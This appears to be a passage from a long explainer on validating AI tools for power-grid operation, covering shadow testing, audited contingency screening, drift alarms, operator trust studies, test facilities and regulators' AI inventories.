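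NESO's *Probabilistic Machine Learning Solution for Dynamic Reserve Setting* (2023) reports that the tool recommended 380 MW less upward reserve on average than the existing method and followed the operator's chosen level of risk more closely. The next step was shadow operation. The project team had found it hard to get feedback from control-room staff, who worked shifts and were often too busy for meetings. An engineer who worked one control-room shift a week and otherwise worked in an office became the link between the two groups.

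For a tool that acts on the grid, a shadow log can be badly misleading. Suppose a battery holds 100 megawatt-hours, and a new controller would empty it between 5 and 6 p.m. The present controller keeps the battery full for the 7 p.m. peak, so the new controller reads a full battery at 6 p.m. and again at 7 p.m., and proposes to empty it each time. The log then contains 300 megawatt-hours of useful discharge, but in live use the battery would have supplied only 100 and been empty at the peak.

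Every proposal in that log may be reasonable for the grid conditions the controller received, but after the first disagreement, those conditions result from someone else's decisions. The controller's own mistakes therefore never build up, and engineers never learn whether it can recover from them. They can simulate the battery's charge under the new controller, but the results then depend on how accurate the simulator is. Shadow operation also can't reveal the oscillation caused by a seventh inverter, because none of the logged commands changes the voltage.

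A live tool also changes the data engineers will later use to retrain it. Holness-Mckenzie reports that batteries received 540 instructions a day in the first week after the British relaunch, up from 260 the week before. Total energy rose by only 8 per cent because the control room was spreading similar amounts over more and smaller sites. By summer 2024, batteries were receiving 1,869 instructions a day, compared with 217 in the three months before the launch. The platform may not account for all of that increase, because NESO had also started giving batteries longer instructions. Either way, a model trained on the control room's behaviour in autumn 2023 would have learned patterns very different from those a year later.

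Giving a new controller limited authority lets engineers measure these effects while little can go wrong. They might let it run one battery on randomly chosen days and let the old controller run it on the others. Switching every hour would give a less reliable comparison, since each controller would start with whatever charge the other had left in the battery. Engineers should then add batteries gradually, because a result from one battery may not hold for twenty.

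### Auditing the contingencies that a screen skips

Operators don't see the dangerous contingencies that a screen wrongly discards. Manoharan (2026), in *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift*, proposes a check that runs each time the operator assesses the grid. It works as follows:

1. A fast linear calculation gives every possible line outage a danger score, based on the worst overload it predicts.
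2. The method picks a random sample of outages, regardless of their scores, and runs a full power flow for each. This is the audit.
3. It tries a strict threshold that would skip only the outages with the lowest scores. From the audited outages below that threshold, it calculates an upper confidence bound on the share of all outages below it that would cause an overload.
4. If the bound is within a budget chosen by the operator, the method tries a looser threshold. It stops at the first one that fails and keeps the last one that passed.
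5. It runs a full power flow for every outage above the chosen threshold and skips the unaudited ones below it.

Stopping at the first failure matters because picking the best of many thresholds would sometimes select one that passed by luck. It also means the first threshold has to include enough audited outages to pass, or the method will skip nothing.

The minimum comes from the same formula as the number of clean trials needed in a backtest. If n audited outages cause no overload, the upper bound u at 95 per cent confidence is

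u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If an audit of n = 19 outages finds no overloads, u is 14.6 per cent. With 18 outages it would be 15.3 per cent, so 19 is the smallest clean audit that supports a 15 per cent budget. If one audited outage causes an overload, the audit needs 30 outages. Manoharan mostly uses 90 per cent confidence, which requires a clean audit of 15 outages, or 27 if the audit size is chosen from eight options after the results are known.

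Suppose an operator has 400 outages to check, a budget of 15 per cent, and an audit of 80 outages at 95 per cent confidence.

| Outages below the threshold | Audited | Overloads found | Upper bound on overload rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 40 | 0 | 7.2% | Pass |
| 300 | 60 | 3 | 12.4% | Pass |
| 350 | 70 | 8 | 19.7% | Fail |

The method keeps the second threshold. Of the 300 outages below it, 60 have already had a full power flow, and the operator skips the other 240. This leaves 160 full calculations in total, 80 in the audit and 80 more above the threshold, and saves 60 per cent of the work.

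### Why thresholds from past data failed

The guarantee holds even if the fast calculation is inaccurate. If the scores are poor, the audit finds more overloads, the threshold tightens and the operator runs more full calculations. The guarantee also holds when conditions change, because each audit samples the grid as it is at that moment.

Thresholds set on past data have no such protection. Manoharan tested them on three public grids under increasing load, allowing a violation rate of up to 0.15 among skipped outages. The rate stayed within that limit on the 300-bus grid but reached 0.5 to 0.86 on the 118-bus grid and a 1,354-bus model called PEGASE. Continually adjusting the threshold helped, but the rate on PEGASE still couldn't fall below about 0.5. Under stress, the fast calculation predicted no overload for 97 per cent of the outages that did cause one, so no threshold on its scores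 could separate those outages from the safe ones.

Other common screens also failed on PEGASE after a change in how the grid was run:

| Screen | Overload rate among skipped outages | Share of outages given a full power flow |
|---|---|---|
| Skip every outage predicted to be safe | 33.5% | 1% |
| The same, with a 10% safety margin | 33.6% | 1% |
| Threshold set on past data | 67.1% | 0% |
| Study the outages with the highest scores | 6.8% | 47% |
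| Audited Selective Verification | 1.1% | 47% |

Studying the highest-scoring outages kept the rate low, but only because the testers ran the same number of full calculations as the audited method had set. An operator without an audit wouldn't know how many to run.

On the 300-bus grid, Manoharan also measured the effect that shadow operation misses. With the same loads, a controller that minimised cost and ignored contingencies raised the share of outages causing an overload from 30 to 61 per cent. A threshold set under the previous dispatch method then gave a violation rate of 16.6 per cent, which was over budget. The audited method kept the rate at 4.3 per cent, but it had to run 84 per cent of the full calculations. The new controller was an optimiser, and tests with a trained model have not yet been done.

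### What a 15 per cent budget permits

Across the three grids, the method saved 29 to 75 per cent of full power flow calculations for a single operating point. On the 300-bus grid, that cut a check of 268 outages from about 3 seconds to 0.8 seconds. The saving on PEGASE is less certain, because the paper gives both 53 and 77 per cent for the same budget. Stressed grids require more full calculations, so operators can't count on the saving when they most need it and must still have enough computing power to check everything.

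Even when the rate is bounded, some skipped outages can still be dangerous. In the example of 400 outages, a 15 per cent budget would allow 45 of the 300 outages below the threshold to cause an overload. The audit found three such outages, so as many as 42 could remain among the 240 that nobody checked. Any one of those 42 would break N-1 security. This method limits only how common the dangerous cases are, whereas a proved worst-case bound covers every input in its range.

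A budget of 15 per cent can also be too easy to meet. In the main tests, only 4 per cent of outages on the 300-bus grid caused an overload, so a tool that skipped every outage would have stayed within the budget on average. Manoharan measured overload rates of just 0.3 to 1.2 per cent among skipped outages. But when the guaranteed budget was 1 per cent, the method saved nothing on the two smaller grids and 24 per cent on PEGASE. The smaller grids have too few outages to support such a strict guarantee.

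The confidence level applies to one assessment at a time. An operator who runs the method every five minutes makes 288 assessments a day, and at 90 per cent confidence the guarantee would allow about 29 of them to exceed the budget. In tests with larger groups of outages, 5.8 per cent of assessments on the 118-bus grid exceeded it, and none did on the other two grids. For 90 per cent confidence that no assessment in a day exceeds a 15 per cent budget, each assessment would need at least 50 clean audits instead of 15.

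The guarantee covers only thermal limits, the loadings at which lines overheat. The audit therefore counts an outage as safe if every line stays within its rating, even if voltage collapses. In Louisiana, MISO's models had shown a voltage problem that a thermal audit could have missed. Manoharan also leaves out outages that split the grid. Any errors in the operator's grid model carry over into the audit.

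Operators can still use the method to decide which contingencies to study first. Manoharan recommends keeping a list of high-impact outages that the tool must never skip, and doesn't propose the method as a replacement for a full check where policy requires one.

### Watching for drift

Drift is a gradual distribution shift during use. Engineers can look for it in the tool's inputs, its errors and the behaviour of its users. Input checks give the earliest warning. Software can flag a reading outside the tested range, a meter that has repeated the same value for an hour, or a month of data unlike the training data. The code for NESO's reserve tool tracks changes in the tool's inputs and in the forecast errors it is designed to predict.

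Input alarms can be false, since new solar parks may change the inputs without making the forecast worse. Error alarms are more direct but slower, and they can also go off by chance. Suppose a forecaster's average error for a day, counting overestimates as positive and underestimates as negative, has a standard deviation of 500 MW. If the days were independent, the average over 30 days would have a standard deviation of

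500 / √30 ≈ 91 MW

and an alarm at three standard deviations, 274 MW, would rarely go off by chance. But if each day's error has a correlation of 0.5 with the previous day's, 30 days are worth only about 10 independent ones. The standard deviation is then 158 MW, and the same alarm would be false about 8 per cent of the time. Raising the threshold to 474 MW restores the original false-alarm rate, though a real bias of 300 MW could then go unnoticed for months. A separate alarm for any single error above, say, 4,000 MW would catch sudden failures.

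For a screen, the random audit also detects drift, because more overloads among low-scoring outages mean the scores have become less reliable. For an advisory tool, engineers should watch how often staff reject its proposals. If rejections fall from one in ten to one in a hundred, the tool may have improved, or staff may have stopped checking it.

### Keeping the old method ready

An alarm is useful only if the operator has a fallback. During the British battery fault, the older dispatch systems were still running and staff knew how to use them. Engineers should test switching to the fallback, including what happens to instructions the new tool has already sent. A fallback system with no record that 40 batteries are already discharging might order the same amount of power again.

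Running two systems side by side can complicate failures. When NESO created instructions in both the old and new systems, it found that the two had to resynchronise their records after an outage, so it decided to move the creation of all instructions to the new platform earlier than planned. In September 2024 it expected to stop using the old systems by March 2027. A second data centre will protect the new platform against the loss of the first, but a software fault would affect both if they run the same version. Once the old systems are gone, NESO will need to be able to restore an earlier version of the new software quickly.

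A rollback has to include everything that affects the output: the model, the code that prepares its inputs, the settings and the alarm thresholds. Restoring only the model could leave it receiving inputs in a format introduced after it was trained. NESO uses software switches to turn individual features on and off, so it can withdraw one feature without removing the whole release.

To reconstruct an incident, engineers also need a record of the inputs as they arrived, the software and model versions, the output, what staff did, and how long the fallback took to start. They should keep the same record for near misses, such as an expensive instruction that an engineer noticed and cancelled. Each incident can then become a permanent test case. A case built from the January battery fault would show whether a later release had brought it back, but it wouldn't have found the February fault, which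 had a different trigger. Engineers therefore need to vary the conditions around each incident as well as replay it.

### Which changes need new tests

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| Retraining on newer data | Backtest, fixed test cases and a short period of shadow operation |
| A new data source, or a new definition of an existing one | Input checks, backtest and shadow operation |
| An updated software library or different computer | Fixed test cases, comparing the outputs number by number |
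| A new line, large power station or data centre | Accuracy on the new grid model, worst-case bounds and dynamic stability |
| More copies of a controller | Dynamic stability with the new number of copies and realistic delays |
| A new market rule or control-room procedure | Recent performance, plus a simulation of the new behaviour |
| More authority for the tool | The limited-authority stage, starting again with a small limit |

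Some of these changes happen outside the operator's control. During the solar project, the external service that estimates solar output redrew its regions. The numbers the unchanged model received no longer referred to the same places, so the developers had to update their data to match the new regions.

Small changes also add up. Between 8 January and 13 March 2024, NESO's four releases included 260 minor changes alongside the main fixes, and it aimed to release an update every two weeks. That is too often to repeat a season of shadow operation for each update. Engineers can run the fixed test cases automatically on every release and reserve the longer tests for the changes in the table. They should also compare each release with the version that last passed the full set of tests, since ten updates that each alter a forecast by 30 MW could together alter it by 300 MW.

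## Giving operators, buyers and regulators grounds for trust

Most people who depend on a tool did not help test it. Operators, buyers and regulators must each decide how far to rely on it based on what others tell them. Trust is their willingness to rely on the tool, and trustworthiness is how well the tool does a stated job under stated conditions. Trust should match trustworthiness, so validation should lower trust when a tool performs worse than people expected.

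*A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) describes how people who trust a tool too much rely on it where its assumptions don't hold, while those who trust it too little ignore it where it works.

Suppose an advisory tool's switching plans are right 95 per cent of the time on an intact grid but only 60 per cent of the time when two lines are out for repair, which happens on one day in ten. An operator working alone is right 85 per cent of the time in either case.

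| Operator's habit | Right decisions |
|---|---|
| Never follow the tool | 85% |
| Always follow the tool | 91.5% |
| Follow it only when the grid is intact | 94% |

An operator who saw only the tool's average score, 91.5 per cent, would follow the tool every day. The operator needs results split by grid condition to know when to stop following it.

### What each party has to decide

| Party | Decision | Useful evidence |
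|---|---|---|
| Operators | Whether to act on this recommendation now | The conditions in which the tool tends to fail, and a quick independent check |
| Engineers | Whether a new version may go live | Full test results, logged inputs and every failed case |
| Managers | Whether to buy the tool and how much authority to give it | The worst credible outcome, the likely saving and the cost of a fallback |
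| Suppliers | What to repair and what to promise | Failures in live use, with enough data to reproduce them |
| Regulators | Whether the company has the risk under control | A list of tools, their acceptance criteria and incidents, and a way to check all three |
| The public | Whether to accept the arrangement | Who is responsible, and a plain account after an outage |

Engineers need the full 80-page test report, but an operator with four minutes to prevent an overload doesn't have time to consult it. A one-line note on the screen, such as "not tested with two lines out", would be more useful to the operator.

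### Keeping operators alert

Automation bias and habitual approval let more bad proposals through. They also erode an operator's situational awareness, which is knowledge of the grid's current state and what is likely to happen next.

Operators build awareness of the grid by solving its problems themselves. Wenskovitch and colleagues describe how an operator resolving a low voltage asks whether there is a capacitor or generator nearby, whether the generator is running, and whether it can start. An operator who only approves the tool's answer skips these questions and may not know which generators are available when the tool fails. CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, likewise warns that less human oversight can weaken people's understanding of how AI-driven decisions affect the grid.

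However, Bessa (2026), in *AINETUS*, points out that control-room staff already work across many screens under a growing mental load, and that conventional tools can be too slow for some real-time decisions. An overloaded operator may miss things that an assistant would prioritize.

Trainers can measure operators' awareness of the grid by pausing a simulated shift, blanking the screens and asking the operators which line is most heavily loaded and which failure would overload it. Comparing their answers with and without the assistant shows whether it improves their awareness.

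Planting errors among an algorithm's proposals makes it possible to measure the catch rate, the share of bad proposals that operators reject. If operators catch 18 of 20, the observed rate is 90 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 68 to 99 per cent. Operators who see a bad proposal every few minutes stay alert, so frequent errors will make the test overstate their usual catch rate. At a more realistic rate of one planted error per 100 proposals, with 40 proposals a day, collecting 20 errors takes 50 days. The test is best run in a training simulator, or with a block that stops any planted command from reaching the grid.

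### TenneT's test with eight operators

TenneT, which runs the high-voltage grid in the Netherlands and part of Germany, has an assistant called GridOptions in its control room. It checks for overloads up to 24 hours ahead and proposes switching plans to prevent them. It displays several options with evidence for and against each, rather than one recommendation to accept or reject. Operators make every decision and carry it out themselves.

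*User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of the tool with all eight senior operators who used it. Each operator worked through 11 small tasks in the control room and answered questions about trust in AI. Three of them then did freer tasks in a further session and afterwards filled in questionnaires on workload and ease of use.

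| Measure | Score out of 100 | Operators |
|---|---|---|
| Success at the tasks | 90 | 8 |
| Trust in AI tools | 69 | 8 |
| Ease of use | 92 | 3 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 0 | 3 |

Four operators completed every task unaided, two had a question about the substation diagrams, and two needed help more often. Nobody failed a task. As a group, they had little experience with AI tools and were neutral about relying on them.

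Eight people is a tiny sample, though they were the tool's whole user group. The figures for workload and ease of use are much weaker evidence because they come from three people, two of whom the researchers picked for doing so well at the earlier tasks. A workload score of zero also suggests that the tasks were much easier than running the grid on a difficult evening.

The larger gap, which Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge, is that GridOptions never gave poor advice during the test. The 90 per cent success rate therefore shows that operators could use the screens, but not that they would reject a bad plan. Operators also sometimes skipped the final diagram of exact switching actions because they thought they already knew what it would contain. Skipping it is sensible if they are right, and a follow-up test could plant an error in the diagram to measure how often they are.

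### PNNL's test with one participant

Wenskovitch and colleagues at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory tested ACAT, a much less mature tool that used a neural network to recommend ways to remove the overloads and voltage problems a contingency would cause. One participant worked through seven scenarios on a simulated 118-bus grid, with and without ACAT, in a replica control room over three part-days.

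The researchers used a chest harness to measure variation in the time between heartbeats, which tends to fall as mental effort rises. They used questionnaires to assess workload and trust. Software logged the time taken, how much each participant changed the grid and any violations left at the end.

On a scale of 1 to 5, average trust in ACAT was between 1.7 and 2.3 in five of the seven scenarios, compared with 3.0 to 3.3 for the written operating procedures. The participant had good reason to distrust ACAT, because it often recommended disconnecting customers, yet the participant solved every scenario without doing so. It never proposed switching a line or starting an idle power station. It also identified places by bus number, while operators know substations by name, so the participant had to translate each recommendation. The participant took longer with ACAT in four of the seven scenarios.

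Better explanations wouldn't have fixed most of that. The tool was weak, so low trust in it was largely justified. Wenskovitch and colleagues conclude that making a system more transparent may not be enough to build trust.

In one scenario, by contrast, the participant took about twice as long with ACAT and reported more effort, but solved the problem with about half as much change to the grid (a score of 182, down from 369). The researchers count this as real help that the participant didn't trust. But the participant had already solved that scenario once without ACAT, and scored 285 in a repeat without it, so practice may account for some of the gain.

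Heartbeat data suggested more mental effort with ACAT in several scenarios, while the workload questionnaire showed very little difference overall. A test that used only questionnaires would have missed the possible increase in effort.

People can also be overconfident in their own judgement. In another scenario, the participant found a plan in the study simulator that removed every violation, then left out one switching action when applying it to the simulated grid. The participant was confident that the other actions would be enough, but violations remained.

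A single participant was enough to expose a problem with the bus numbers, which the developers had overlooked and could easily fix. Small early trials are well suited to finding such faults. But one participant can't establish how much operators in general would trust ACAT, or whether it would make them faster. Estimating how often operators catch bad advice requires many more participants and, above all, trials that include bad advice.

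### Explanations can persuade without helping

An explanation may help an operator find an error, or it may only make the advice more convincing. Suppose 90 of every 100 recommendations are sound, and testers count the recommendations that operators accept.

| | Sound advice accepted | Unsound advice accepted | Right decisions overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 80% | 40% | 78% |
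| With explanations | 95% | 55% | 90% |

With explanations, operators accept more of both the sound and the unsound advice. Their right decisions rise from 78 to 90 per cent, but they are no better at telling sound advice from unsound, since the gap between the two acceptance rates is 40 points in both rows. If rejecting sound advice loses ten minutes and accepting unsound advice can black out a district, they were safer without the explanations. Testers should therefore report the two acceptance rates separately.

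*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) compares four kinds of explanation for cyber security analysts sorting real alerts from false ones, and records each time an analyst changes an initial judgement after reading an explanation. A test with grid operators could do the same, provided it counts corrected mistakes separately from new ones.

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) measures people's trust in an AI answer separately from their trust in the information supporting it. In one condition, a language model wrote that information and took a stance on whether the answer was true. The model was told to justify the answer, but when the answer was wrong, it sometimes explained why it was wrong instead. Explanations are much more useful to an operator if they can contradict the advice instead of always supporting it.

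An explanation should give operators the facts against a proposal as well as those for it. In the example of the city with two main lines, a tool might propose connecting the weak third line "because this reduces the load on each main line from 550 to 450 MW". That reason is true and persuasive, but it omits the more useful fact that losing a main line would put 338 MW on the third line, which has a limit of 250 MW. GridOptions gives evidence for and against each option, but TenneT's study didn't compare this with a plain recommendation, and PNNL's study varied only whether ACAT was present. Whether explanations help grid operators catch errors is still an open question.

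### AI4REALNET's 62 indicators

TenneT's study belongs to AI4REALNET, a European research project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic control. Bessa, who coordinates the project, gives a budget of about €4 million and an end date of March 2027. *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, the European Commission's summary on CORDIS, describes an evaluation scheme with 62 indicators and 12 scenarios, covering reliability, adaptability, efficiency, and operators' trust, workload and ability to work with the tool. Programs imitate cyber attacks and equipment failures so that testers can measure how well an AI agent copes and recovers.

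A scheme with so many indicators makes weaknesses harder to hide, but it also gives a new tool more chances to look better than the old one by luck. If the two were equally good, and each of 62 independent comparisons had a 5 per cent chance of favouring the new tool, it would appear better on about three. Before anyone runs the tests, a buyer should choose the few indicators that will decide the purchase.

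AI4REALNET's *Evaluation and test protocols* sets out two validation campaigns to produce its results. CORDIS lists publications from the project, including TenneT's study and the tests of an agent with altered measurements, but no results from either campaign. The project is also developing software to predict when an AI agent is about to fail. If it works, it could warn operators when to trust the agent less. It would need the same scrutiny as any other alarm, because operators who get no warning may trust the agent more than before.

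### Testing by users, suppliers and outsiders

| Tester | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The operator's own staff | They know their grid and can use confidential data | They may lack time or skills, or want their project to succeed |
| The supplier | It can inspect the model and test every release | It chooses the cases and profits from a pass |
| An independent laboratory | It has no stake in the sale and can compare products | It may lack the buyer's grid model, and the version it tests soon changes |

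A test's independence depends on its terms as well as on who runs it. Suppose an unsafe tool has a 20 per cent chance of passing at any one laboratory. A supplier who tries five laboratories and publishes only the best result has a 67 per cent chance of getting a pass to publish. A buyer should ask for every test the supplier commissioned, including those it stopped early.

The three kinds of evidence work best together. A supplier can test each release, a laboratory can set cases that the supplier has never seen, and the operator can repeat the important cases on its own grid. A small operator may have to rely on the supplier's and laboratory's tests, but it can still solve a few dozen of its own cases with conventional software and compare the results with the algorithm's.

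### Test facilities in the United States and Europe

In 2025, Idaho National Laboratory launched Testing for AI Grid Resilience (TAIGR), a voluntary programme modelled on CyTRICS, a US government scheme that looks for cyber security weaknesses in industrial control equipment (Huffman, 2025). A related project, AMARANTH, funded by the US Department of Energy, addresses the industry's worries about AI safety and resilience. The laboratory has its own test grid, which runs at up to 138 kilovolts, so researchers can try AI-assisted controls on full-size equipment without risking anyone's supply.

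The need is plain from TAIGR's first workshop, where many suppliers keen to sell AI tools acknowledged that they had no systematic way to evaluate the risks. At launch, the programme's working groups still had to write the test procedures. Huffman reports no test results and no plan for a certificate. A voluntary programme also has a built-in bias, because suppliers with weak products can stay away. (The US government's Mjölnir testbed, which lets users attack their own models, has the same limitation.)

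In Europe, AI-EFFECT is linking existing laboratories into a shared facility. CORDIS's *Accelerating trustworthy AI for Europe's energy transition* describes four national centres. The Danish centre will test AI that coordinates electricity with district heating, including on the island of Bornholm. The German centre will compare AI with conventional engineering methods for managing congestion on local grids, the comparison buyers most need. The Portuguese centre focuses on data sharing with customers' consent. The Dutch centre extends a research control room at Delft University of Technology. Enlit World's *How AI can be a trusted ally in Europe's energy transition* reports that the Dutch centre works with TenneT and will support studies of how operators and AI make decisions together.

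Sarmas, Lucas and colleagues built EnerTEF, another European facility. Their paper, *A federated Artificial Intelligence testing and experimentation facility* (2026), reports trials on a hydropower forecast, a local grid and a municipal building in Athens. Its figures show why outsiders should check such reports.

For the Greek hydropower plant, Sarmas and colleagues write that adding weather data improved the forecast. Their own scores point the other way.

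| Forecast | Typical error (MWh a day) | Share of variation explained (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| Model with weather data | 252.3 | 0.19 |
| Model without weather data | 244.7 | 0.24 |
| Same day last week | 244.8 | 0.24 |
| Last known value | 150.4 | −1.98 |

Weather data made the model slightly worse, and without it, the model did only as well as repeating last week's output. When forecasts are scored on the same test days, the one with the smallest error must also explain the most variation. The last row doesn't fit this pattern, so the researchers must have scored that forecast on different days or made a mistake.

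In the Athens building, a learned controller for heating and cooling reportedly raised the share of rooftop solar power used on site from 41.2 to 63.4 per cent and cut peak demand by 14 per cent. These figures are also inconsistent. With the old controls, the building reportedly exported 96.4 megawatt-hours, or 58.8 per cent of its solar output. That implies an output of about 164 megawatt-hours, of which the building used about 68. Adding the 242.6 megawatt-hours it imported gives a total demand of about 310, so solar power met about 22 per cent of demand, but the paper gives 28.1 per cent. Outside readers can find such problems only because Sarmas and colleagues published the underlying figures, which many suppliers don't.

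National metrology institutes, which maintain a country's measurement standards, could also help build trust, because they neither sell forecasting tools nor run grids and they specialise in stating how uncertain a measurement is. The GridData project, which developed the ten-part framework tested on Dutch load data, began in June 2025. Kok and colleagues list its subjects as congestion, frequency events, slow oscillations, power quality and equipment faults. The project plans to produce test data from software models and laboratory grid simulators to measure how reliable different methods are. Suppliers and buyers could then check a tool against the same reference data.

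| Facility | Who pays | Published so far | Certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAIGR and AMARANTH | US Department of Energy (AMARANTH) | Aims and approach | None announced |
| AI-EFFECT | European Union | Plans for the four centres | Procedures planned |
| EnerTEF | Users, under planned charges based on use | Three trials by its builders | Alignment with European processes planned |
| GridData | European research project | A draft framework and provisional congestion results | None announced |

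None of these facilities has yet certified a grid tool. If one does, the certificate should name the exact version, the range of conditions it was tested under and the changes that would invalidate the certificate. A certificate for the product in general would soon be out of date because the software changes with each update.

### New York asks utilities to list their AI

Regulators often don't know which tools are in use. On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities to report every use of AI in their operations within 60 days. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that utilities must also disclose their policies and procedures, which the commission will compare with commonly accepted frameworks for governing AI. The commission is worried about invented answers, misconfiguration, cyber attacks and tools that fail outside familiar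 conditions. Utilities must then file twice a year, according to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026), and the commission will use the information to decide what rules it needs.

The order defines an AI system as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. That could include conventional optimisers as well as neural networks, which is useful because the British dispatch platform that sent out instructions at £99,000 per megawatt-hour was an optimiser. But the resulting list could also give a customer-service chatbot as much space as a tool that affects power flows. The commission would do well to sort the entries by their worst credible outcome.

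The utilities are reporting on themselves, although Utility Dive's headline calls this an audit. Self-reporting has been a weak point in New York before. Newsday's *State Comptroller criticizes DPS for failure to monitor utility compliance* reports that in 2020 the state comptroller's auditors found that the commission's staff had used inaccurate utility data "without verification" to calculate measures such as electric reliability. The commission's chairman at the time, John Rhodes, disputed much of the audit and said the data were for information only. WXXI News' *Utility rate probe status unclear after N.Y. comptroller responds to lawmaker* (2026) reports that the present comptroller repeated the finding in a letter about electricity bills.

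A utility could list a demand forecaster in its inventory of algorithms and attach an excellent testing policy without disclosing that the forecaster had failed on the hottest evenings. The regulatory commission could ask for the acceptance criterion, latest test result and test date for each tool that affects operations. It could then choose a few tools at random, request their logs from one difficult day and have an independent engineer reproduce the results.

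Connecticut may follow with a similar review. WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general and consumer counsel have petitioned for one, which would cover each system's level of human oversight and the outside suppliers involved.

### What a validation report should contain

A useful report begins with a claim specific enough to be proved false, unlike "the model is highly accurate." Here is a summary, with invented results, for the imaginary tool that sets reserves on a 50,000 MW grid.

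| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The reserve for forecast errors will be too small in no more than 1 hour in 1,000 |
| Tested range | Demand of 25,000 to 55,000 MW, −5 to 38°C, no hurricane warning. Only 60 test hours had demand above 48,000 MW after sunset |
| Result | 14 short hours in a two-year backtest of 17,520 hours |
| Failures | All 14 hours fell on three hot evenings. The largest shortfall was 1,900 MW |
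| Changes since the test | Engineers retrained the model in March and repeated the backtest. A 600 MW data centre opened in May, and nobody has tested its effect |
| Accountability | The head of operations planning approved the tool. The shift manager can return to the fixed reserve at any time |

In the backtest, the tool fell short in 14 of 17,520 hours, or 0.08 per cent, which meets the criterion of 0.1 per cent. However, the entry on failures shows that those 14 hours came from only three events. If such events occur independently, observing three in two years is consistent, at 95 per cent confidence, with a long-run average of up to 7.75 every two years. At the same length per event, that would mean 36 hours of shortfall, or 0.2 per cent, twice the permitted rate. Two years of data are therefore too few to establish that the tool meets the criterion in the long run. A manager could reasonably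 approve it for mild days and keep the fixed reserve above 35°C.

Reports tend to leave out failures because they look bad, but failures are the part operators can use. A shift manager who reads that an algorithm's output was too low on three hot evenings knows when to be suspicious of it. If the testers found no failures, the report should describe how hard they looked.

The entry on changes keeps people from relying on an old validation pass for a new tool or a new grid. Someone has to maintain that entry, which is one reason to name a person responsible for the tool. That person also needs the authority to withdraw it. If the contract makes the supplier responsible for the model and the operator responsible for its inputs, it should also specify who investigates when each blames the other.

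### Publishing results without exposing the grid

Full disclosure would let outsiders repeat the tests, but it could also help an attacker. For example, a report might reveal that a screening tool misses the loss of a particular line whenever a particular power station is off. An intruder could use the same detail that an engineer needs to repair the tool to choose a target and a time.

Much of a report carries no such risk. An operator can publish the acceptance criteria, the number of test cases, the share of dangerous cases the tool missed and the size of its worst error without naming a line or substation. It can also publish full results for a standard public grid, so that outsiders can check the method, and give the regulator the results for its own grid. Results on the two grids may differ widely, as they did in tests of grid foundation models, so the public version should at least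 state whether the tool did worse on the real grid.

Outsiders can also test a tool without receiving the data. EnerTEF plans to send models to where the data are stored, and a company could similarly run a laboratory's test program on its own computers and release only the scores. Because the company would still control the data and could leave out its worst days, the laboratory should choose the dates.

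Suppliers' trade secrets, such as their training methods, deserve some protection. But a model's error rate on hot evenings wouldn't help anyone attack a substation, so a supplier that refuses to disclose it is protecting its sales. Buyers can specify in the contract which results they may share with regulators and with other operators considering the same product.

An operator that has to keep a report confidential can publish a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. If the tool later contributes to an outage, investigators can recalculate the code to check that the report is unaltered, then read it to establish what the operator knew when it approved the tool.
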